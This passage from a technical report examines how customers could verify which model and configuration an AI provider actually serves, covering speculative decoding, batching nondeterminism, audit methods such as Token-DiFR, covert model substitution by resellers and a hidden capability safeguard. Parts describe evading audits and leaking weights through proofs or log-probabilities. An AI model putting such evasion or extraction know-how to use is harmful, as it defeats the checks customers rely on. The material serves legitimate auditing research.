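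Song's proof system does not allow the standard rule, because the token depends on the draft model's probabilities as well as the target's probabilities and the random number for that step. Song allows a different rule, in which the server works out the token that the target would have produced with that random number and accepts the draft token only if it matches. At the first mismatch, the server keeps the target's token and discards the rest of the draft. *ReAnchor* (2026) describes a rule of this type that also preserves the target's distribution. Under such a rule, the verifier can ignore the draft model, which affects only how fast the answer arrives.

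In the example, this wastes no more drafts than the standard rule if the provider gives both models the same random number between 0 and 1. The target writes "thirty" if the number is below 0.6, and the draft model does so if it is below 0.9. They disagree only between 0.6 and 0.9, so the server accepts 70% of drafts, as it does under the standard rule. If the models chose their words independently, they would agree only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With a full vocabulary, the server could still accept fewer drafts than under the standard rule, and Song does not report how much speed a production service would lose.

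Some systems deliberately accept more drafts than the standard rule allows. *Hibana* (2026), which runs models on devices whose processor and GPU share memory, changes the acceptance probability to

$$\min\left(1, e^{s}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Setting $s$ to zero gives the standard rule, and a larger $s$ accepts more draft tokens. At $s = 0.5$, the factor $e^s$ is about 1.65. In the example, the server would always keep "thirty", since 1.65 × 0.6/0.9 is more than 1. The output would be "thirty" 90% of the time, matching the draft model's distribution instead of the target's. *Hibana* relaxes the rule only for tokens that the target ranks highly, but "thirty" is the target's first choice, so this restriction would not prevent the change in distribution.

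In *Hibana*'s tests, relaxing the rule to $s = 0.5$ raised the number of accepted tokens per pass by 26 to 43%, with no clear loss in accuracy. Many customers might be happy with that trade, but a provider that makes it no longer serves the target model's distribution and should advertise that it serves a combination of the two models. The table shows what a verifier needs under each rule, besides the target model and the text.

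| Acceptance rule | Whose distribution comes out | What the verifier also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The target's | The draft model, the random seed and a label for each token |
| Match the target's own choice | The target's | The random seed |
| Relaxed | A mixture of the two models | Everything for the standard rule, plus $s$ and the limits on which tokens qualify |

### Why other customers' requests change the numbers

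During decode, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory at every step, whether it is generating the next token for one request or for fifty. Batching spreads each read over many requests, and no large provider could give it up. It leaves the model unchanged but changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

The order of addition matters because floating-point formats keep a limited number of digits. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each addition gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Neither order is wrong, but the results differ in the last digit the format keeps.

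A GPU adds thousands of numbers for every value it computes, working on pieces in parallel. A small batch doesn't provide enough work to fill the chip, so the software may split each long sum into several parts and add the subtotals at the end. With a large batch, it can keep each sum whole. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces several such choices in current serving software. In the attention code, the number of parts depends on the batch. In the code that combines results from several GPUs, the method depends on how much data the batch sends.

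The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks. If "thirty" scores 12.031 and "sixty" scores 12.030, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

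Xin and colleagues tested how load affects output by sending 1,319 school mathematics problems to the serving program SGLang at three levels of load. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points. A customer therefore gets the model it paid for at any load, but an auditor who reruns a request and compares the text would often accuse an honest provider.

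Integer sums, unlike floating-point sums, don't depend on the order of addition, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) builds on that property. Providers that keep floating point can make the arithmetic independent of the batch, let the auditor tolerate small differences, or record enough about the batch to repeat it.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

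A batch-invariant kernel is a GPU program that adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of these kernels in 2025. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that they reduce throughput by about 20%. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes built on the same idea.

These modes can be very slow. On four H100s, Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency per token, although the worst results came from tests where requests arrived faster than the slowed server could handle. *BlockLock* (2026) also found that vLLM's mode more than doubled latency. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs deterministic output can force the whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. A provider that offered verification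 to only a few customers would slow down everyone who shared a batch with them.

Later designs remove most of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result only because the serving program switches between kernels, or between a kernel's settings, as the load changes. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that makes these choices and finds the few values that need to stay fixed, which numbered six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for the Qwen model. It then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest fixed values for a given kind of traffic. With those values, serving was batch-invariant in every test, and latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal.

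The fixed values are fast only for the traffic the provider tuned them for. When Xin and colleagues tuned the Qwen model for short chats and then sent it long documents, one workload took 4.17 times as long as with the right values. A large provider gets both kinds of traffic and would probably keep separate groups of servers for them. Outputs also match only between servers with the same hardware and layout, so the provider would have to record which group handled each request.

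Other designs keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable size so that the software makes the same choices each time. A similar approach in *BlockLock* added 5.4 to 6.9% to latency, but these figures come only from tests with four requests at once and models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. *LLM-42* lets the fast kernels run, then rechecks tokens in a fixed order and redoes any that differ. It can be limited to selected requests, which would suit a provider that sells verification as an option. But in Xin and colleagues' tests with a small model, handling even 2% of requests this way left typical latency 15 to 20% higher than with Detent, which makes every request deterministic.

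An auditor can save time when checking a finished answer by processing the whole text at once, as in prefill, although the provider generated it one token at a time. This check requires both methods to give the same numbers, in addition to batch invariance. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an H200. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the numbers matched in all 384 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 for Gemma 3 4B with the same attention software. Gemma also failed many of the tests that changed only the batch.

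Qin and colleagues' own serving program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs cover its scheduling and main kernels. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. They tested only small models on a single GPU.

There is little evidence from production. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports minimal overhead from the batch-invariant kernels it built for its V4 models. That is the only result here at the scale of a frontier model, and it is the company's own statement. Xin and colleagues used realistic request patterns and up to eight GPUs, but not live traffic or models spread over several servers. Still, a provider could plan for a loss of 4 to 17%, which is similar to the overhead of confidential mode.

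### Tolerating small differences

DiFR takes the other route and accepts that the numbers will not match exactly. Its main version, Token-DiFR, requires the provider to share the random seed that it used to choose tokens. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise generated from the seed. The auditor runs the claimed model over the finished text, adds the same noise and finds its own winner $\hat t$ at each position. If the provider reported token $t^*$, the score for that position is

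$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

The score is zero when the two agree, which happened for over 98% of tokens from honest providers. It is small when rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, and tends to be larger when the provider ran another model. The auditor caps extreme values and averages the scores over many tokens.

Because the noise is fixed, a provider has very little room to hide a change. Checks based only on the text's probability are easier to evade. Karvonen and colleagues evaded one by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its average score matched, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

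The method's sensitivity depends on the size of the change. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with false alarms held to 1%, and rated detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the weights were quantized to 4 bits, detection scored 0.98 after 300 tokens. When only the key-value cache was quantized, to 8 bits, it scored 0.59 after 300 tokens and 0.93 after 3,000. When the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.1, detection was no better than guessing even after 10,000 tokens, because honest servers with different GPUs varied by as much. The method did detect this change when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

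The law firm's list of clauses might be 500 tokens long. From that one answer, an auditor could probably tell whether a 4-bit model had written it, but not whether the provider had compressed the cache. A second version, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit weights from two to four tokens if the provider saves a short random summary of the model's internal values. This version cannot check how the server chose its tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions.

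Token-DiFR adds no overhead while the provider serves a request. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested it by sending 2,000 prompts to each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero so that no shared seed was needed. Groq's answers looked close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but at least two of them were using an older prompt template, which may explain much of the gap. This kind of audit mainly catches honest mistakes, because a dishonest host could serve the real model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

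Both versions need the model's weights, so only the provider or an auditor it trusts can run the check on a closed-weight model. The tolerance also has to fit the provider's software. The configuration that exceeded Song's error bounds used a default setting of PyTorch, the library that much of this software builds on. This setting stores some partial sums at low precision. With a small Qwen model, three quarters of the tested prefill results for two operations exceeded the permitted error, by up to 31 times.

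### Recording the batch and replaying it

The third option is to leave the serving software unchanged and record what the auditor needs to repeat the computation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes this approach. Cankaya argues that almost all the apparent randomness in GPU inference comes from deterministic software that makes different choices under different conditions, so a record of those conditions should be enough.

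The auditor needs to know the GPU type, the exact weights, how the provider divided the model across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one integer per step. If the server mixes prefill and decode in the same step, it also has to record the length and type of each request in the batch.

Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and another common library on rented GPUs and repeated each test under fixed conditions. The results matched bit for bit, even between different physical cards of the same type. Varying the number of other requests in the batch often changed the results, but varying their text never did. An auditor could therefore fill the batch with dummy text without seeing other customers' prompts.

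The exceptions came from atomic additions, which add partial results in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, and recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce it. In these tests, atomic additions appeared only in some software for integer-quantized models. One Qwen model gave varying results with one quantization kernel and identical results with another, so a provider can often avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel.

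The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. It reproduced the internal values of Qwen3-4B exactly in nearly all tests. The exceptions were some short inputs on H100s, where Nvidia's library uses a proprietary kernel. The program is slow, but an auditor only has to check a sample. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen responses gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one in 1,000. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors could recompute such a sample in a day.

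The title's claim about performance is plausible, because the provider changes only its logs. But Cankaya did not measure the throughput of a server that keeps these logs or test a production service. The emulator covers dense models, whereas most frontier models are mixtures of experts. However, several mixtures of experts gave identical results when Cankaya reran them under the same conditions.

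Two features of production systems could also make the record longer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in a mixture of experts, the experts that process one customer's token can depend on the other requests in the batch. Some servers also quantize intermediate values to 8 bits with a single scale for the whole batch, set by the largest value in it. Another customer's unusual text could then change how the server rounds the values it computes from the law firm's contract. Xin and colleagues say their method cannot handle this single-scale quantization. In either case, the auditor might need the whole batch, including the other customers' prompts. The provider could avoid the quantization problem by using a separate scale for each token.

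The table compares the main methods for dealing with batching.

| Method | Largest model in its tests | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 1.67–10.3 times the latency per token |
| Detent, from Xin and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |
| Fixed batch shape, from *BlockLock* | 14 billion | 5.4–6.9% more latency |
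| Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues | 30 billion | None while serving, but it must share its seeds |
| Exact replay, from Cankaya | 4 billion for the emulator | A log entry per step, with no speed measurements |

### Cached prompts and dropped context

If the law firm asks a second question about the same contract, the provider can reuse the key-value cache from the first instead of processing all forty pages again. This saves a lot of computation, since about 64% of prompt tokens repeated the previous turn in the chat traffic that Xin and colleagues replayed. Reusing the cache does not change the model or the text it reads, and the model still writes a new answer instead of returning an old one.

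Song's proofs cover a cached prompt without any addition by referring to the record of the original computation, provided that the cache came from the same committed model. Rounding is again a risk for exact recomputation, because a server that starts from a cache may group its sums differently. Qin and colleagues' serving program reuses a stored section only if every token before it is identical, and their proofs show that the result then equals a fresh computation. Compressing the cache when moving it between servers changes the numbers, and Song's design requires the provider to declare this.

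A provider drops context when it cuts off the last ten pages of a contract or deletes parts of the cache to save memory. The answer is then based on only part of what the customer sent. Proofs and recomputation can detect this because they start from the full request, though a proof that allows for rounding will miss the loss of text that barely affected the answer. A provider that wants to shorten long inputs can keep its service verifiable by publishing its rule for shortening them, since a verifier can apply the same rule.

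### If the engineering were free

With perfect software, providers could keep all the savings from batching and prefix caching, and any auditor with the weights could still reproduce every answer. Speculative decoding would also be compatible with verification under either acceptance rule that preserves the target model's distribution. A provider could even keep using 4-bit weights, relaxed acceptance and shortened inputs if it disclosed them.

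A provider that offered verifiable serving could no longer lower the precision, accept more draft tokens or trim long prompts at a busy hour without telling anyone. It would have to explain even changes that no customer could notice in the answers.

Verification would have some value to the provider too. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Regular comparison with a reference model could have caught it sooner. But a provider can run that comparison internally without publishing the results. The first provider to publish the hours at which it switches to 4-bit weights could look worse than a competitor that does the same without disclosing it.

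## Routing, fallback models and unannounced changes

When the law firm's request arrives, the provider's software picks a server for it. Large providers run a popular model on many servers, which can differ in chip, software and settings, and some requests go to a different model. A model commitment would expose a switch to other weights, but not a smaller reasoning budget or a new system prompt. Most of the faults and hidden changes that Anthropic has described since 2025 seem not to have altered the weights.

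### From a model name to a server

Some model names in an API include a release date and always refer to one version. Others refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the provider can switch them to new weights without breaking a promise. A customer who wanted to check the model served under one of these names would first have to look up the name's current commitment.

The provider's load balancer then sends the request to a server with room for it. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and says it holds all three to "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The same weights can run on each, but an auditor needs to know which chip ran a computation to repeat it exactly. If several hosts offer the same model, a router also chooses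 among them. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing APIs, fixed the host and switched off fallback routing to get clean reference measurements through OpenRouter.

Providers may also redirect a request to a fallback model if the requested model is overloaded or a safety filter blocks the request. In a staged release, they send a small share of traffic to a new version first, so that they can catch faults before they affect most customers. Providers can also edit their hidden system prompts at any time. The table shows how a commitment to the weights would affect each practice.

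| Practice | Would responses still match the commitment? | What the provider would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading requests over identical servers | Yes | Nothing |
| Using several types of chip | Yes | The chip type, if auditors repeat the computation exactly |
| Running some servers at lower precision | No | A second commitment |
| Fallback to another model, because of load or safety | No | The other model's commitment |
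| Staged release of new weights | No, for customers who get them early | The new commitment, before anyone gets a response from it |
| New system prompt, reasoning budget or context limit | Yes | Nothing, unless the commitment also covers settings |

A provider could keep all of these practices by publishing more commitments. Staged releases are the most awkward, because competitors could infer from a new commitment that a release was under way. The commitment would reveal nothing else about the model, and the provider could hide the timing by publishing spare commitments in advance.

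A provider could cover its settings by hashing its system prompt and configuration together with the model weights. The prompt would stay secret, but the published hash would change with every edit. A provider that adjusts its prompts often may not want customers to trace disappointing answers to those edits.

### Two pools at a busy hour

Suppose a provider serves one model from two pools of servers, and responses from both carry the same model name. Pool A runs the advertised configuration and pool B runs a cheaper one. Pool A handles every request in quiet hours, but at peak the provider sends a random 10% of requests to pool B. If the law firm submits 50 contracts at peak, about five go to pool B, and the chance that none do is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

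The provider could publish a single commitment to pool A's weights and attach evidence to every response, such as an attestation or a proof. If pool B ran different weights, its responses would fail the check, so the provider would have to stop using pool B or admit that it exists. But every response would pass if pool B ran the same weights with a smaller reasoning budget, and the firm would learn nothing about pool B.

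The provider could instead publish a list of permitted configurations, including their settings, and show that each response came from one of them. This would rule out undisclosed configurations. But the firm still couldn't tell which five contracts went to pool B, and nothing would stop the provider from sending all of its traffic there, so a careful customer would have to assume it was getting the cheapest configuration on the list.

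If each response carried a label naming the configuration that produced it, the firm could identify the five contracts and run them again at a quiet hour. The label has to be part of the evidence rather than a text field that the server fills in.

Competitors could also learn from the labels. Anyone could send 900 short requests at peak, count the labels and estimate pool B's share to within about two percentage points. A provider that was short of chips would therefore reveal the shortage hour by hour. The list would keep the share private, so the provider would have a commercial reason to prefer it even if labels and the list both cost nothing to implement.

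Without such evidence, the firm would have to detect pool B from the answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, simulated this by mixing stored answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. They used 25 questions that Astra usually answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. When each Astra answer had a 10% chance of being replaced with Luna's, their test flagged none of 1,000 simulations. It flagged 4.0% when the chance was 25%, and 77.7% when it was 50%.

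The test did better when the substitute was a weaker model, flagging 94.1% of simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 5 at a rate of 10%. But Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers, so all these figures are optimistic. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* goes further and estimates the share of substituted answers, also in simulations.

### Fallback that customers can see

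Anthropic's API already has versions of the list and the label, though neither comes with evidence. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how customers can have another Claude model answer instead. Customers can name up to three fallback models from a list that Anthropic publishes for the requested model, or they can let Anthropic choose. Anthropic does not publish the routing it uses for each model when it chooses.

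In both cases the response includes the name of the model that answered. A marker shows where one model took over from another, and the usage record lists every attempt. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses don't include the marker, so the customer has to check the model name or the usage record to see that the fallback model answered.

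Overload does not trigger this fallback. If the requested model has no capacity, the customer gets an error. API customers have to opt in to the fallback, whereas the Claude apps switch models by default and show a notice, according to an Anthropic support page.

The same request can still produce different results depending on where the customer buys access. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, states that the fallback option has no effect on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure. The software records which model produced each response, so a tester can at least separate the requested model's results from the fallback's.

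OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. According to an OpenAI help page, users who make some requests about cybersecurity or biology see a message warning of a delay for extra safety checks. They can wait, or retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

These practices would fit easily into verifiable serving. The developer would publish a commitment for each fallback model and bind the existing model name to the evidence. The routing rules could stay private, because the customer only needs to know which model answered.

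### Faults that a commitment would miss

In August and September 2025, some Claude users received worse answers for weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, dates one problem with Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and says that its impact grew from August 29. In the postmortem that followed, Anthropic described three overlapping bugs, which InfoQ summarises:

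- A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.
- Misconfigured TPU servers corrupted the output of Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. For Sonnet 4 this lasted from August 25 to September 2.
- A compiler fault on TPUs, the token-selection bug mentioned earlier, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

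For that hour on August 31, Anthropic was mistakenly in much the same position as the provider with two pools. The description suggests that the misrouted requests reached the same weights in a different set-up. If so, a check on the weights would have passed, but a label naming the server configuration could have exposed the error quickly.

The compiler fault would have been harder to catch. Attestation would have correctly identified which software was running, but not that it was faulty, and a label would have looked normal. Finding the fault required checking the computation itself, by recomputation or a proof. A proof works only if its rules describe the intended calculation and not the faulty version.

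In the postmortem, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and the incident report contains a similar denial. No public evidence contradicts this, but customers cannot confirm it. The denial also covers only quality, not whether the configuration is the same at every hour. If the denial is true, Anthropic would give up less than the two-pool provider by proving what it serves, because it has no load-based substitution to lose.

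In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made a second round of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and explained this to users in the product. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. On April 16, it told the model to write less, and two Opus models scored 3% lower in a later evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

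Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a check of the weights behind each API response would have correctly passed throughout, even though users experienced what looked like a worse model. A commitment that covered Claude Code's settings would at least have shown users that the system prompt changed on April 16.

Such a record might have helped Anthropic's engineers too. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first. One of its remedies is to introduce risky changes more gradually. That should catch more faults, but more configurations will be in use at once.

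### A safeguard that customers could not see

Anthropic also provides the clearest documented case of a large developer deliberately hiding a change in individual responses. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic explained in the 319-page system card that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would not know when this had happened.

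According to an excerpt from the original card reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic would keep these requests on Fable 5 rather than send them to a different model, but would alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction with "steering vectors", or fine-tune a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

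After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes a fallback to an Opus model instead.

The original policy was public, unlike a reseller's secret model substitution, but customers could not tell which answers it had affected. A commitment to the weights would not have helped much, because altered prompts and steering vectors leave the stored weights unchanged. Such a commitment would also be identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one set of weights and differ in their safeguards.

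A proof of the full computation would have been harder to evade. Steering vectors and fine-tuned parameters change the computation, so the proof would fail unless Anthropic had declared them. It would also fail for an altered prompt if it covered all the text the model read. However, random checks would rarely have found the safeguard. At one proof per 1,000 requests, only about one request in 3.3 million would be both affected and checked.

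Anthropic could have kept this safeguard under a published list of configurations if the list included the weakened version and each response showed only that it came from one of the listed configurations. A label on every response would have made the safeguard visible. Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms, and a visible block may teach them how to rephrase a request. A provider could therefore object to labels on safety grounds, even if it never substituted models to save money.

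### How often endpoints differ from what they advertise

Most evidence of concealed substitution comes from outside audits that compare an endpoint with a trusted reference. The best-known early audit used model equality testing, a 2024 statistical test that compares two sets of answers. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, according to *AgentProv* by Wang and colleagues. Honest hosts can also fail the test, so this result is not a rate of fraud.

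Later audits examined companies that resell closed-weight models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models from the structure, style and correctness of their answers. They then tested ten gateways, services that offer many developers' models through one API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models without documenting where requests go, often in countries where the model's developer does not sell. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, a broader group of resellers, and repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later.

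| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 31 commercial Llama endpoints | 11 differed from the reference |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 on nine gateways | 13% to 97% of answers recognised as GPT-5, against 97% on the official API |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 11 failed a fingerprint test, and three more deviated substantially |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | Nine differed on at least one model |
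| Wu and colleagues, second round | 19 of the same relays | Eight differed on at least one model |

On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Results could also vary between models at the same reseller. One gateway's answers looked like GPT-4o 86% of the time when customers asked for GPT-4o, but looked like GPT-5 only 35% of the time when they asked for GPT-5.

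A relay's price was a weak guide to whether it would be flagged. In their first round, Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They flagged six relays in both rounds, three only in the first and two only in the second.

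One relay that failed only in the second round charged the official price. Its accuracy on the GPT-6 Astra questions matched the official API's in the first round but was 25 percentage points lower in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not been awarded yet. This pattern would fit a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model, although Wu and colleagues could not identify the model.

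A reseller can also change the input. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues could check the balance at only one of these relays, and it charged customers for the extra tokens.

None of these audits measures how common substitution is across the market. Zhang and colleagues chose popular services, and Wu and colleagues included only relays with English sites that accepted cards or PayPal. A test can also fail for reasons other than substitution. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus gave 6 correct answers out of 40, then 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* also found that the same model could fail when the settings changed.

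There is less recent evidence on hosts of open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues ran a small test of five Llama hosts. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which presents an audit method for such hosts, found little detectable link between its measures of deviation from the reference and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which suggests that a host can differ from the reference and still answer about as well.

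### Why the audits reveal little about large developers

Audits of closed-weight resellers use the developer's own API as the reference, so they cannot detect faults in it and offer only a little indirect evidence about it. Across several data collections by Wu and colleagues, the official APIs answered 95.2 to 99.2% of the questions correctly for GPT-6 Astra and 96.8 to 100% for Claude Opus 5. These scores make it unlikely that all requests were going to a much weaker model during those tests. They do not rule out sending 10% of Astra requests to Luna, a substitution that the same test never detected in simulations.

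Applying the resellers' failure rates to large developers would also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the operators of 15 of the 17 shadow APIs did not clearly identify themselves, and that four of the services had closed by the time the paper appeared. A large developer has more to lose if customers discover a substitution.

A customer who trusts the developer but not the reseller needs only the developer's signature. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add one to existing APIs. Customers could require a request to fail if no signature is available, so that a reseller could not quietly omit it. If an approved intermediary changes the prompt or the answer, it adds a signed record of the change. Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt.

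Guan has tested a prototype only in simulations. But digital signatures are a mature and inexpensive technology, so cost does not explain why large developers have not added them to ordinary responses. One reason may be that many of these resellers break the developers' terms of service, and a signature that protected their customers would also let them prove that they were selling the real model.

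## Secrecy of weights and serving code

A closed-weight provider might refuse to offer verifiable serving for fear of giving away its weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. This fear is mostly misplaced for attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, which can tie a response to a set of weights without showing the customer any of them. Some other methods do reveal weights, and even a zero-knowledge proof may reveal smaller details such as the model's size. Attestation also makes it harder to keep the serving code secret, because it gives the customer a fingerprint of the serving stack that is useful only if someone outside the company can read the source.

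### What a commitment reveals

A model commitment is a hash of the weights, and nobody can reconstruct hundreds of gigabytes of weights from a 32-byte hash. But anyone can check a guess against a plain hash. A competitor with a leaked file could hash it to find out whether it was genuine. If the provider had also hashed its hidden system prompt, someone could try likely prompts until one matched.

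A provider can prevent outsiders from checking guesses about the data against its commitment by hashing the data together with a salt, a secret random number. Song uses 256-bit salts, which nobody could guess. If a salt leaked, outsiders could check their guesses, but the provider still couldn't use it to cheat. Hosts of open-weight models can omit the salt, because their customers need to compute the same commitment from the published files.

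### What a proof reveals

Some proofs reveal the weights. Sable's proofs do so gradually. The spot checks by Anchuri and colleagues reveal weights directly, because the checker needs them to recompute each path. For Llama-2-7B, one proof contains 3.14 megabytes of intermediate values before compression, and adding the weights roughly doubles its size. If each proof revealed 3.14 megabytes of the model's 14 gigabytes of weights, and the random paths covered the model evenly, 10,000 proofs would expose nearly 90% of the weights.

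FlashProve hides the weights but requires the provider to publish the model's architecture, including the number and width of its layers. Competitors could use these details to estimate what the model costs to run. Song wants to hide the architecture too, along with the number format and whether the model is a mixture of experts. The first version of FlashProve-Next still reveals the rough dimensions of a dense model.

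Weights are harder to hide across millions of proofs than in one. To commit to a row of weights, the provider encodes it as points on a curve. Enough points determine this kind of curve, just as two determine a straight line. If each proof shows the checker a few points, someone who collects enough proofs can reconstruct the row. Mixing random numbers into the row raises the number of points needed, but enough proofs would still reveal it. This is probably why one FlashProve commitment can cover only a limited number of batches. Song avoids this limit by checking the points inside the proof, where the customer never sees them.

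A proof's size and timing can also leak information. A larger proof might reveal that the hidden prompt is longer, so Song pads the proofs to a fixed size and releases them at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready early. The provider must also use fresh random masks for each proof. If it restored a server from an old snapshot and reused a mask, an attacker could subtract one proof from another to cancel the mask.

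### When an honest server cannot produce a proof

If a provider serves a floating-point model but proves the computation of an integer copy, the two sometimes choose different words, and the provider then has no valid proof to send. Whether this happens depends on numbers inside the model, so the customer can learn something about those numbers from a missing proof. Song calls this the refusal-bit leak.

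Strict zero knowledge requires that someone who knows only the public information could imitate everything the customer sees. An imitator could not know which requests should fail. If a share $p$ of requests fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, an attacker who sends $2^{20}$ requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. Song concludes that any nonzero failure rate breaks the guarantee once an attacker sends enough requests.

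This shows that a leak exists, but not that anyone could use it to steal a model. Each request reveals at most one bit, and far less on average if failures are rare. At one failure in a million, a million requests can reveal at most about 21 bits in total. Even at a full bit per request, copying 400 billion weights of 4 bits each would take at least 1.6 trillion requests. An attacker who found requests close to the point of failure might learn something about a hidden system prompt, which is much smaller. The leak is therefore a weak reason to withhold the proofs, though it is a reason to improve them.

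The error bounds in FlashProve-Next are meant to remove the leak by ensuring that an honest server can always produce a proof. If the server's software exceeds those bounds, the leak returns. The provider couldn't hide such a failure by declaring an outage, because the timing of the outage would reveal the same bit. Song proposes that the provider disclose the incident and then fix or withdraw the configuration, which would limit the leak to requests already made. Failures caused by a crashed machine leak nothing, because they don't depend on the model's hidden numbers.

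### Log-probabilities and random seeds

Log-probabilities have already leaked part of several production models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell = Wh.$$

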